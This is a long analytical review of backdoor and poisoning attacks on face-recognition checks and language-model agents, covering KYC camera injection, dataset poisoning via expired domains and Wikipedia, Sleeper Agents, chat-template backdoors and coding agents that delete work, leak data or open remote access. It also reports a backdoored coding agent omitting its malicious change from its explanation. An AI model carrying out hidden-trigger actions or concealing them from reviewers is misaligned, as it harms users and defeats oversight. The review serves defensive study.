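Kaspersky told ZKTeco about the flaws before publishing them, but did not know at the time whether patches were available. It had found the flaws itself and did not report that anyone had used them to break into a building. Its advice was mostly ordinary network security: updating the terminals, keeping them on a separate part of the network, changing the default passwords and using QR codes as little as possible.

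### What fraudsters do instead

The evidence of actual crime comes mainly from remote identity checks, often called KYC ("know your customer"), in which a bank or another company asks a new customer to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. These checks are harder to secure than a door terminal because the person being checked owns the phone and can interfere with its camera.

Fraudsters use both presentation attacks and camera injection. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes criminals who feed prepared video into a check through a virtual camera, and others who replay genuine photos or videos stolen from the victim. It reports that Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, found a 165% rise in deepfake detections in a year. That rise could reflect better detection as well as more fraud, and the figure excludes fakes that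 succeeded. Entrust (2026) also reported that sophisticated document fraud had increased twentyfold in 2026.

In July 2026, the Bangladeshi government's incident response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, warned in *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026) that GoldPickaxe, a banking trojan that can steal victims' facial data for use against banks' face checks, was active again. It was the first known iPhone malware able to do this, and there is now an advanced Android version.

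Sellers on the messaging service Telegram offer stolen biometric data and virtual cameras, and promise that their tools get past the checks of well-known financial companies, according to Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks*. These sellers have a reason to exaggerate. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a more neutral source, draws on an analysis of 17 face-swapping tools. Many were still imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person convincingly in real time.

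One such product became public in August 2026, when *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) described a toolkit that makes fake photos and videos look like live camera footage. It can supply both the identity document and the selfie, and can falsify what the phone reports about its model, location and security (ID Tech Wire, *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video Into Live KYC*, 2026). Even a good antispoofer, certified against masks and printed photos, may have little to detect if the injected video shows a real person.

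Cybernews researchers who studied the toolkit found no case in which a real provider had accepted a false identity through it, and thought that few people might have used or downloaded it. The toolkit requires a heavily modified phone, which most people could not set up, but someone who has prepared one can try the toolkit against many services.

Cybernews recommends that providers send each user an unpredictable challenge from the server and check that the movement in the video matches the phone's motion sensor readings. It also advises treating a phone's report that it is secure as only one sign among several.

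Enrolment is exposed to the same kind of attack. ID Tech Wire also reported that, in the same month, the company Reality Defender enrolled a synthetic face in a test of Google's selfie sign-in. An attacker who enrols a synthetic face does not need to impersonate the enrolled person later, because the stored face is one the attacker made.

*Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, November 2026) summarises the broadest test. Over eight months, the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo tested eight banking and financial apps and five biometric software kits for Android. App developers use such kits instead of writing their own face checks. The researchers got past every app and kit with at least one technique.

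This result doesn't show that every financial app is open to fraud. If a quarter of all such apps could resist these techniques, a random sample of eight would still include no resistant apps about 10% of the time. "At least one bypass" can mean anything from a trick that works every time to one that works occasionally on a specially prepared phone. A bank may also have other checks that stop a fraudster who gets past the face check.

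### Absent or unseen

One way to read this record is that attackers haven't used backdoors because they have had easier options.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What helps to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap or replace a stored face | Administrator rights on the computer | Enhanced Sign-in Security |
| Add a face to a door terminal | A way to reach a terminal with the flaws | Patches and a separate network |
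| Inject a false picture or video | Images to inject and a way to feed them in | Unpredictable challenges and checks on the server |
| Put a backdoor in the face model | Influence over the model's training or files, and an insider's enrolment for an all-to-one attack | A trusted copy of the model |

This explanation fits ordinary fraud well. A criminal who wants to open a bank account this week can buy a virtual camera and stolen images of someone's face. Backdooring a supplier's antispoofer would take much longer and would help only against companies that use that supplier.

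The other reading is that backdoors are present but nobody has noticed them. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against backdoors than it would be against a more visible attack. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that at least one widely used product has a backdoor at 10%. If the public would learn of such a backdoor 90% of the time, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 1%. If the public would learn of it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. These figures are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth for a closed product whose backdoor produces normal-looking matches.

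The fact that a backdoor would leave few traces is no reason to believe that hidden backdoors exist. The same argument would apply to any attack that leaves few traces, and there is no unexplained series of break-ins that a backdoor would help explain. Fraud investigations could provide better evidence if operators kept the pictures from successful logins that later proved fraudulent. They could then look for the same object on unrelated faces, which might be a trigger, and run the pictures through a trusted copy of the model. Without those pictures, an investigator would probably blame a deepfake or a stolen photo, which are both common.

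The easier routes are a good explanation for why criminals in a hurry would not use backdoors, but a weaker one for a dishonest supplier or a foreign intelligence service. Swapping faces in Windows Hello requires administrator rights on each computer, whereas a backdoor in a popular software kit could reach every company that installs it. Deleting and re-enrolling every face would not remove a backdoor in the antispoofer. A supplier or intelligence service might think such a backdoor worth months of work, especially once companies have closed the easier routes.

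## Surveys of apps, datasets and practitioners

Incident reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. Several research groups have instead measured exposure, meaning how many apps, datasets and companies would give an outsider the access needed for a backdoor. Exposure is common, but most of the data dates from 2020 to 2023, and an exposed system may never have been attacked.

### Models inside Android apps

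Many phone apps include a neural network in their installation file, so anyone who downloads the app also gets the model. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) tested how many of these models an attacker could replace. They collected 43,507 apps from Google Play, most of them popular, and found 116 that contained a model built with TensorFlow or its mobile version, TFLite. They then used a program to try to add a backdoor to each model and put the model back in its app.

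"Success" here means only that the altered app still worked normally, which happened in 54 cases, or 47%. Li and colleagues show a trigger working in only three of the apps: a traffic sign reader, a face authentication app and an app that recognises banknotes for visually impaired people.

Of the 62 failures, 34 happened because the app resisted repackaging, for example by checking its developer's signature. The other 28 came from limits of the researchers' program, such as unfamiliar file formats, which a determined attacker could probably overcome. The share of apps vulnerable to this method was therefore between 47% and 71%. Nine of the 54 apps were demos or software libraries, but 21 had more than 100,000 downloads each, including a payment app with over 100 million. The published list doesn't describe the apps' models, so the payment app's model may have had nothing to do with security.

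Li and colleagues changed only their own copies of the apps. To harm anyone else, an attacker would have to persuade people to install the altered app or replace the model on their phones some other way. An attacker who can get a victim to install an altered app could also change its ordinary code, for instance to skip the face check, but a backdoor is harder to spot. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, flagged none of the altered apps.

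The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the accuracy of the trigger detector on photos with and without the trigger, taken by 30 volunteers. The attack success rate was lower, at 89.3% for an icon on a phone screen and 58.1% for a handwritten letter. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points in five standard image models.

### Later counts of models in apps

The figures for face authentication are more worrying. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) found liveness checks in 872 apps, or 59% of the apps in its sample that ran machine learning on the phone. More than 100 apps used on-device models for banking and loans. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, and one face detection model appeared in 77.

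If the supplier of that liveness model had planted a backdoor, it could therefore have reached all 81. Sharing the model also helps defenders a little, because a copy that someone else had altered would have a different hash from the rest.

According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the same research found that 41% of machine learning apps did not protect their models, and that the researchers could still extract models from 66% of the others. In total, about 80% of the apps had models that were either unprotected or extractable. Extracting a model is easier than replacing it on someone else's phone, but it lets an attacker study the model and prepare an altered version.

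Later surveys show no clear trend. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 apps, over thirty times as many per app. Much of the gap must come from what each group searched for, since Wei and colleagues looked only for TensorFlow and TFLite models. The larger study succeeded with about 49% of models, or 34% of distinct models.

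Protection seems to vary a lot. In a small pilot test, *THEMIS* (2025) found that an earlier extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. DeepPayload's main result, its count of apps that accept a replaced model, is more than five years old, and there appears to be no later count.

DeepPayload added an extra branch to the network, and Li and colleagues suggested scanning models for such unusual structures. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer attacks that leave the structure unchanged, which this scan would miss. Li and colleagues also recommended checking the model's signature when the app loads it, which would still catch an altered file.

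Huang and colleagues argue that access to a model is not enough to exploit a system. An attacker also needs to get the altered model onto the victim's device and the trigger into the model's input, which the phone's owner normally controls. Supplying the trigger is much easier in face authentication, because the person trying to get in is the one in front of the camera.

Nearly all these numbers are about Android. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a November census of the models in Apple's operating systems, notes that these models have had almost no systematic public study. Apple devices contain hundreds of them, including models that sort text messages and analyse every photo in the library. Apple ships and updates them itself, so an attacker could not reach them by repackaging an app.

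### Buying a piece of a dataset

Most papers on data poisoning assume that an attacker can alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked whether an outsider could do this.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions or names attached, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise copyright problems. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images later. If a website's domain name has expired by then, someone else can buy it and supply different images. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets in 2022 and checked prices again in July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset.

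| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces, 2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub (faces, 2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face (faces, 2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| LAION-400M (captioned images, 2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
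| COYO-700M (captioned images, 2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

The face datasets were the most exposed because they are old and more of their domains have expired. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled about 600 photos in FaceScrub or 4,400 in VGG Face, but not the names attached to them. These figures are weak evidence about commercial face checks, since suppliers rarely disclose their training data and may use private collections.

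To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested such an attack on a model of their own. Replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. This attack used no trigger, so it shows that a domain buyer's images can influence a model, but not that they would plant a backdoor. Earlier research had found that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset was enough, but in those attacks the attacker could also change the captions, which a domain buyer can't do.

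Carlini and colleagues then looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset, only one domain met both conditions, and it was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, though they inspected only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains with changed images. This is decent evidence against a large, careless attack on those two datasets, but they could have missed a small one.

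Text datasets have a similar weakness. Many language models train on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They thought such high rates were unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits and bans accounts. But an attacker might need far fewer articles, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in later laboratory experiments.

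### What the dataset maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six, including LAION-400M, then published a hash of each image so that a downloader can reject any image that has changed. The researchers also added this check as an option to the most popular download tool.

Strict hash checking can discard much of a dataset, which gives users a strong reason to leave it off. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

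Publishing hashes also does nothing if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem with its copies. Carlini and colleagues proposed randomising the copying order or delaying publication until editors had reviewed recent changes, but they do not report that Wikimedia did either.

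As with model files, a matching hash is no help if the attacker's image was already online when the maintainer first collected the data.

### What practitioners say about attacks

Surveys of people who build machine learning systems can cover private companies, whose data and models outsiders can't inspect. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the means to protect their systems, detect attacks or respond to them. Grosse, Backes and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with other security problems. This confusion makes answers to later surveys harder to interpret.

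Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described something the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning. Two of these were data poisoning. In one, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The other was described only vaguely. Neither description mentioned a trigger.

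The survey also included a made-up threat, training data that would delete the model after training. Participants rated it lower than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. The concern participants reported about backdoors is therefore weak evidence of how common backdoors are.

### The access researchers assume

A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), is more useful because it asked practitioners who could access their data and models rather than what they feared. It collected answers from 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 and compared them with the assumptions in published attacks.

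| Assumption | How common in 32 backdoor papers | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data | 20 papers | Fewer than 10.7% drew that share of their data from public sources |
| The attacker alters less than 10% | 12 papers | 20.4% drew that share from public sources |
| The victim fine-tunes someone else's model | 12 papers | 48.1% did this |

Only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could access their training data directly, and 4.7% said that outsiders could access both the training data and the model's inputs, as a typical backdoor attack requires. These figures exclude indirect access through public data, which Carlini and colleagues studied. At least 42% of the participants who said outsiders could not access their training data took some of it from public sources.

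Research on backdoors has often assumed that attackers have more control over data than is realistic, while the use of other people's models is very common. Only 24.3% of survey participants said they used no third-party models. The survey doesn't distinguish between models from well-known laboratories and models uploaded by unknown accounts, though the risks are very different.

The choice of participants may also have biased the results. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, including one for machine learning security. Their margin of error of about 6% accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and this sample was not random. People interested in security may be more likely both to answer and to notice attacks. Companies with something to hide may not answer, and one person declined the 2022 survey because of confidentiality.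 Participants could also report only the access they knew about.

There is very little evidence from 2025 and 2026. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a 2023 conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a sample of 12 is too small to show how common any practice is.

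### How often anyone checks

No published survey appears to cover how often practitioners check their training data or the models they download. The 2023 survey asked how easily participants could assess the quality of their data, but the researchers could not use the answers, which clustered around the middle of the scale. They say nobody knows what quality checks companies apply to public data.

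The closest evidence comes from comments in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues. Among participants who explained why they considered poisoning irrelevant, the most common reason, in 14 answers, was that outsiders could not reach the data. Five answers mentioned people reviewing the data, and five mentioned another defence. The researchers did not ask these participants directly about checks, so the counts do not show how common checks are.

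For downloaded models, a survey could start by asking whether practitioners record the exact version and hash, read the chat template, and check again after each update. These precautions would have helped against the templates Malspark found.

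## Laboratory experiments on text models

Nearly half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned a model that came from someone else, while few thought outsiders could reach their training data directly. Laboratory experiments cover both kinds of access. When the attacker could only add text to the training data, a few hundred documents were enough to make a model write gibberish in response to a trigger, but making it take harmful actions required far more. An attacker who supplies the finished model, or just the template that comes with it, can do much more damage.

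### From poisoned classifiers to sleeper agents

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020), Kurita and colleagues extended the idea behind BadNets from images to text by poisoning pretrained models of the kind that other people download and adapt. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind DeepPayload) attacked toxicity detection, translation and question answering. A backdoor in a translation model can attribute statements to someone who never made them, and a reader who doesn't know the original language has no way to tell.

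Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) whether safety training could remove a backdoor. They trained a model to write secure code normally but vulnerable code when the prompt contained a simple cue, such as a particular year. Subsequent safety training did not remove this behaviour. Microsoft cited this failure in *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) as a reason to develop new defences.

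Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves and controlled the fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one. But it does mean a company can't assume its usual safety training will remove a backdoor from a model it got from someone else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites similar findings that backdoors in pretrained models can persist when someone adapts the models and can carry over to new tasks. Some of the newer experiments below support this, but there are exceptions.

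### When the attacker can only publish text

An attacker with no connection to a developer can still put text on the web and hope it ends up in the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported what was then the largest experiment on data poisoning. They trained 72 models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

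The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model would not expect the words in a text. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the results. A rise in perplexity of 50 already meant that the text was clearly worse. One hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 worked at all four model sizes.

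| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400–500 |

A set of 250 documents was enough to poison both the smallest model and the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much text. Earlier research had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, in which case an attack that needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. With 250 documents the effect was weaker in the smallest model, but with 500 the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

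The larger models had more parameters than the smaller ones and more clean training data. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models again on half and on double the usual amount of text. Each time, the backdoor appeared after the model had been trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

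A likely reason is that an unusual trigger phrase hardly ever occurs outside the poisoned documents, so even a million extra pages of clean text would contain almost no examples of the phrase followed by normal writing that could weaken the backdoor. If this is right, a trigger made of common words might behave differently, because the clean data would contain many such examples. In practice, developers can't rely on the size of a dataset to protect against poisoning. Filters also have to be very good, since one that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250.

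A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is low-stakes. It could make the model useless for reading certain web pages, but the user would notice at once. Anthropic chose gibberish partly because the researchers could measure it without further training, so the main experiment didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the steps that turn a base model into a product. Anthropic also notes that in earlier work, more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safeguards, was harder to plant.

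Anthropic argues that attackers have more trouble getting their pages into a dataset than with the number of documents they need, and that anyone who could guarantee a place for one page could simply make it longer. Carlini and colleagues studied two ways to get content into a dataset, using expired domains and carefully timed Wikipedia edits.

Nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be enough to backdoor the largest models. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, those documents would make up about 0.000004% of the text, and there appears to be no published test near that scale.

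### Poisoned web text and harmful commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker the same limited access but a more dangerous goal. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that works on a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker when the trigger appeared.

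With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent issued the harmful command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text of a kind already found on the target's computer, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to insert. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about the same as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command, so the 92.7% can't be compared with single-try rates from other experiments. An agent that issued the command on only 8% of independent tries would score about 93% on this measure. The measure is defensible, since a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

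The attack also used a lot of poisoned text, since a share of 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens in 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the command appeared on just 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries, in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in Anthropic's experiment. The two experiments differ in other ways, but 250 documents are clearly not generally enough to take over an agent.

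The attack's success rate with the ordinary trigger rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. This is evidence against the idea that larger models might be safer. It doesn't help settle whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more, because all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they trained had 4 billion parameters, and they say that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had.

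The backdoor barely changed during the later, clean training. It worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. This supports Hubinger and colleagues' finding, and here the attacker had no access to fine-tuning. But survival depended on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. With a second kind of document, tested with the same trigger and model, the backdoor worked on only 3.2% of prompts by the end. The stronger kind reads like ordinary technical prose, so a filter has little to detect.

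### When the attacker supplies the weights

Someone who trains a model and publishes it can use as much poisoned data as they like. The risk then depends on whether a user would adopt the model and whether the trigger would appear in its input.

A fixed trigger phrase can look out of place in a message. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead used a style of writing as the trigger, such as legal or archaic English, which left no single word to search for. They attacked seven models, including some from the Llama, Phi, DeepSeek and GPT families. When triggered, the backdoored models still answered the user's question but added a sentence with a link chosen by the attacker. One style worked at least 97% of the time on tasks the attacker had not known about in advance, and no more than 2.5% of ordinary inputs set off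 the backdoor.

Even a 2.5% false-trigger rate could expose the attacker. An assistant that handled 400 ordinary messages a day might add the strange link to ten of them, and someone would eventually ask why. The disguise also works better against software than against people. An invoice enquiry in archaic English may pass a filter that looks for unnatural text, but it would puzzle anyone who read it. The attack therefore makes most sense where a model reads messages before any person does.

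A specific person's natural voice can also trigger a backdoor, as Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed with speech-to-text models in *You Are the Trigger*. The attacker needed control of the fine-tuning and as little as two minutes of genuine recordings of the target. On new recordings, the backdoor replaced the target's words with a fixed sentence 90.2% of the time in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Parakeet, both widely known models.

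In another test, the speech model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 96.9% of the target's transcripts. Krčo and colleagues passed these transcripts to agents running on GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Because the backdoor was in the speech model and not in the agents' own models, a company could have checked the agents' models thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

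These speech backdoors have weaknesses that the headline results don't show. The result for Whisper-medium varied by about 14 percentage points between training runs. On one set of recordings not used in training, the backdoor raised the model's word error rate from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a customer might well notice when testing the model before buying it. Parakeet's error rate rose by only about one percentage point on the same recordings. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor, which makes this one of the exceptions to Hubinger and colleagues' result.

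### Coding agents

Coding agents read and edit a project's files and run commands, often with little supervision. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, tested backdoors in two small Qwen models that people can run on their own computers. The trigger was in material that the agent read during an ordinary task, and it made the agent delete the user's work, leak the commands the user typed or open the computer to remote access.

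With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the attack worked in at least 86% of trials on tasks like those in training. On five unfamiliar software projects, the average success rate was 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the harm. Doubling the number of poisoned examples raised this to between 84% and 95%. The attack the researchers tried never worked on the unfamiliar projects when there was at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

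That last result is fairly good news for a company that trains its own agent on outside data. The clean set held about 2,400 examples, so even 240 poisoned ones were not enough. The result doesn't help a company that downloads a finished agent model, because the publisher can mix clean and poisoned data in any proportion. It also shows that a backdoor may look much more reliable on tasks from its training set than it would be in use, so testers shouldn't measure it only on those tasks.

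Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary coding. A second round of training on normal tasks reversed much of this loss in the smaller model, which then scored 35.6% on one benchmark, against 31.0% for the clean original. The larger model recovered less. Counting tasks on which it ran out of time, it solved 47.3% of a set of real software problems, against 54.3% for the original, so a buyer who compared the two would have had a reason to keep the original.

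The extra training barely weakened the backdoor, whose success rate in the larger model fell from 84.1% to 83.8%. This agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because the attacker ran the training and had no wish to remove the backdoor. A defender might choose different data or train for longer.

Syros and colleagues also found that in the successful attacks, the model mentioned the trigger in its written reasoning before acting. Versions that did not mention it worked in at most 1% of trials on unfamiliar projects. An operator who kept and reviewed the reasoning could therefore have found signs of the attack, although other researchers have trained models whose reasoning looks harmless during an attack.

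The second weakness was dependence on the software around the model. The smaller model's success rate fell from 97% in the program the researchers had trained it for to 37% in a program with different tools. An attacker can also use this dependence. Syros and colleagues made versions that acted only in one chosen program and that passed tests in another. A company should test an agent in the program and with the tools its staff will use.

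In the Microsoft article *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. An attacker who can edit a model's weights directly doesn't need poisoned data. Changing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to plant a backdoor, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

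### When the attacker changes only the template

An attacker can also republish someone else's model with an altered chat template, without changing the weights, as timdedid did in the campaign that Malspark found. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* tested this on 18 open-weight models from seven families. The researchers ran every model with a clean and an altered template, each with and without the trigger.

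In the first test, the altered template included an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the user's question contained the trigger. With both the altered template and the trigger present, average accuracy on simple factual questions dropped from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent, and many would have been hard to spot. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

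In the second test, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. No model included the address unless the trigger was present. When it was, the models included a visible link about 90% of the time and succeeded somewhat less often when they had to hide or encode the address.

The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models in four programs for running language models, and the results barely changed. This is to be expected, because each program fills in the template before the model reads anything and so passes the model the same hidden instruction. Switching to another program does not protect against the backdoor if the new one loads the same template.

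Results varied much more between models than between programs. With the trigger, the largest Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, while a small Qwen model got 68% right. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models did worse. The researchers suggest that a model that follows instructions more faithfully is easier to exploit, since the attack puts an instruction in a place the model has learned to trust. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

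They then gave three models tools and ran them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered attempts, and in less than 1% without the trigger. The model with the 19% rate rarely refused, so its lower rate is not a sign of caution. In nearly half of its failures it concentrated on the user's task and overlooked the hidden instruction, and in over a quarter it reached its reasoning limit before finishing. A longer limit might well have raised the rate.

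Two demonstrations used popular agent software. A shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and still completed the purchase, so the customer had no reason to suspect anything. A coding agent added the attacker's code to a web application in all five of its triggered trials. These demonstrations show that the harm is possible in real software, but the AgentDojo results are a better guide to how often it happens, because the demonstrations had so few trials. An attack that worked only half the time would succeed in four trials out of four about once in 16.

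Anyone who compares the template with the original developer's version can see the extra instruction, which is the main limit of this approach, though companies that customise their own templates will also see many harmless differences. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. Malspark found the malicious templates 17 months later.

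### An office assistant that reads incoming mail

A backdoor can cause anything from a nuisance to a serious breach, depending on what the model is allowed to do. Wei and colleagues had in mind the kind of model a company downloads to help its staff with email, because an attacker can deliver the trigger for a backdoor in such a model just by writing to the company.

At first, the assistant can only summarise messages. The attacker sends an enquiry in the trigger style, and the assistant ends its summary with a link to the attacker's website. So far, the backdoor has only affected the text of the summary. An employee might click on the link and give away a password, or might ignore it.

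The company then lets the assistant send routine replies and save good answers for later. The link can now reach customers under the company's name. It can also reach people whose messages never contained the trigger, because the assistant reuses the saved answer. Deleting the model would not remove that answer from the company's files.

An assistant with access to old correspondence and web search can write better replies, but the two permissions together also give an attacker a way to get private data out, even though each looks harmless alone. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built backdoored agents that leak data when a user's question contains certain everyday terms from the user's field. The agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server inside an apparently normal search request. It also answers the question, so the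 user sees a helpful reply.

The attacker's server can also answer the search. Zhang and Pei had it return relevant material with subtle cues that led the agent to ask for more details, which the agent could leak in its next request. They report that the attack worked in three fields and on three kinds of model. The attack needs an agent with stored information and unrestricted internet access, a combination they say is common in systems people build from open-weight models. A service that allows connections only to a fixed list of sites is less exposed.

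Once the company lets the assistant pay invoices or run programs, the attacker no longer needs an employee to click on anything. In Krčo and colleagues' simulated bank, the result was a transfer. Hu and colleagues' experiment produced a command to run whatever program the attacker had placed online, and the attacker could change that program later without altering the model again. If the assistant runs with an employee's full permissions, the attacker can do almost anything the employee could.

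The office tasks in AgentDojo give some idea of how often a backdoor succeeds once an assistant has tools. With an altered template, the three models carried out the attacker's goal in 71%, 62% and 10% of triggered attempts. In those tests, the trigger was in the user's own request rather than an incoming email, and the template checked only the user's latest message. An application that pastes each email into that message would therefore let any sender set off the backdoor. Passing emails to the model separately, as tool output, would stop them from triggering this template, but not a backdoor like the one Syros and colleagues trained to respond to tool output.

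In a second set of agent tests in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, warning the model to ignore suspicious instructions reduced one model's attack success rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks. Two milder measures, marking off outside text and repeating the user's request, hardly changed the attack success rate.

Limits outside the model are more dependable because they don't depend on how the model behaves. Hu and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky actions. The email assistant, for example, could be allowed to search the web or read old correspondence while handling a stranger's message, but not both. It could prepare a payment, but a separate system would check the recipient against the company's records.

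A person who approves the assistant's actions needs to see the actions themselves, such as the full address of a search request or the account number on a payment, because the model's description of them can be incomplete. When the backdoored coding agent added the attacker's code, its explanation to the developer covered all the legitimate changes but omitted that one.

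## Laboratory experiments on face recognition

Most early experiments with face backdoors used closed-set systems, which are classifiers with a fixed list of people. The network has one output per person, and the attacker trains it to give one employee's name to anyone wearing the trigger. The products that people use to log in or open doors are usually open-set systems, which compare embeddings instead.

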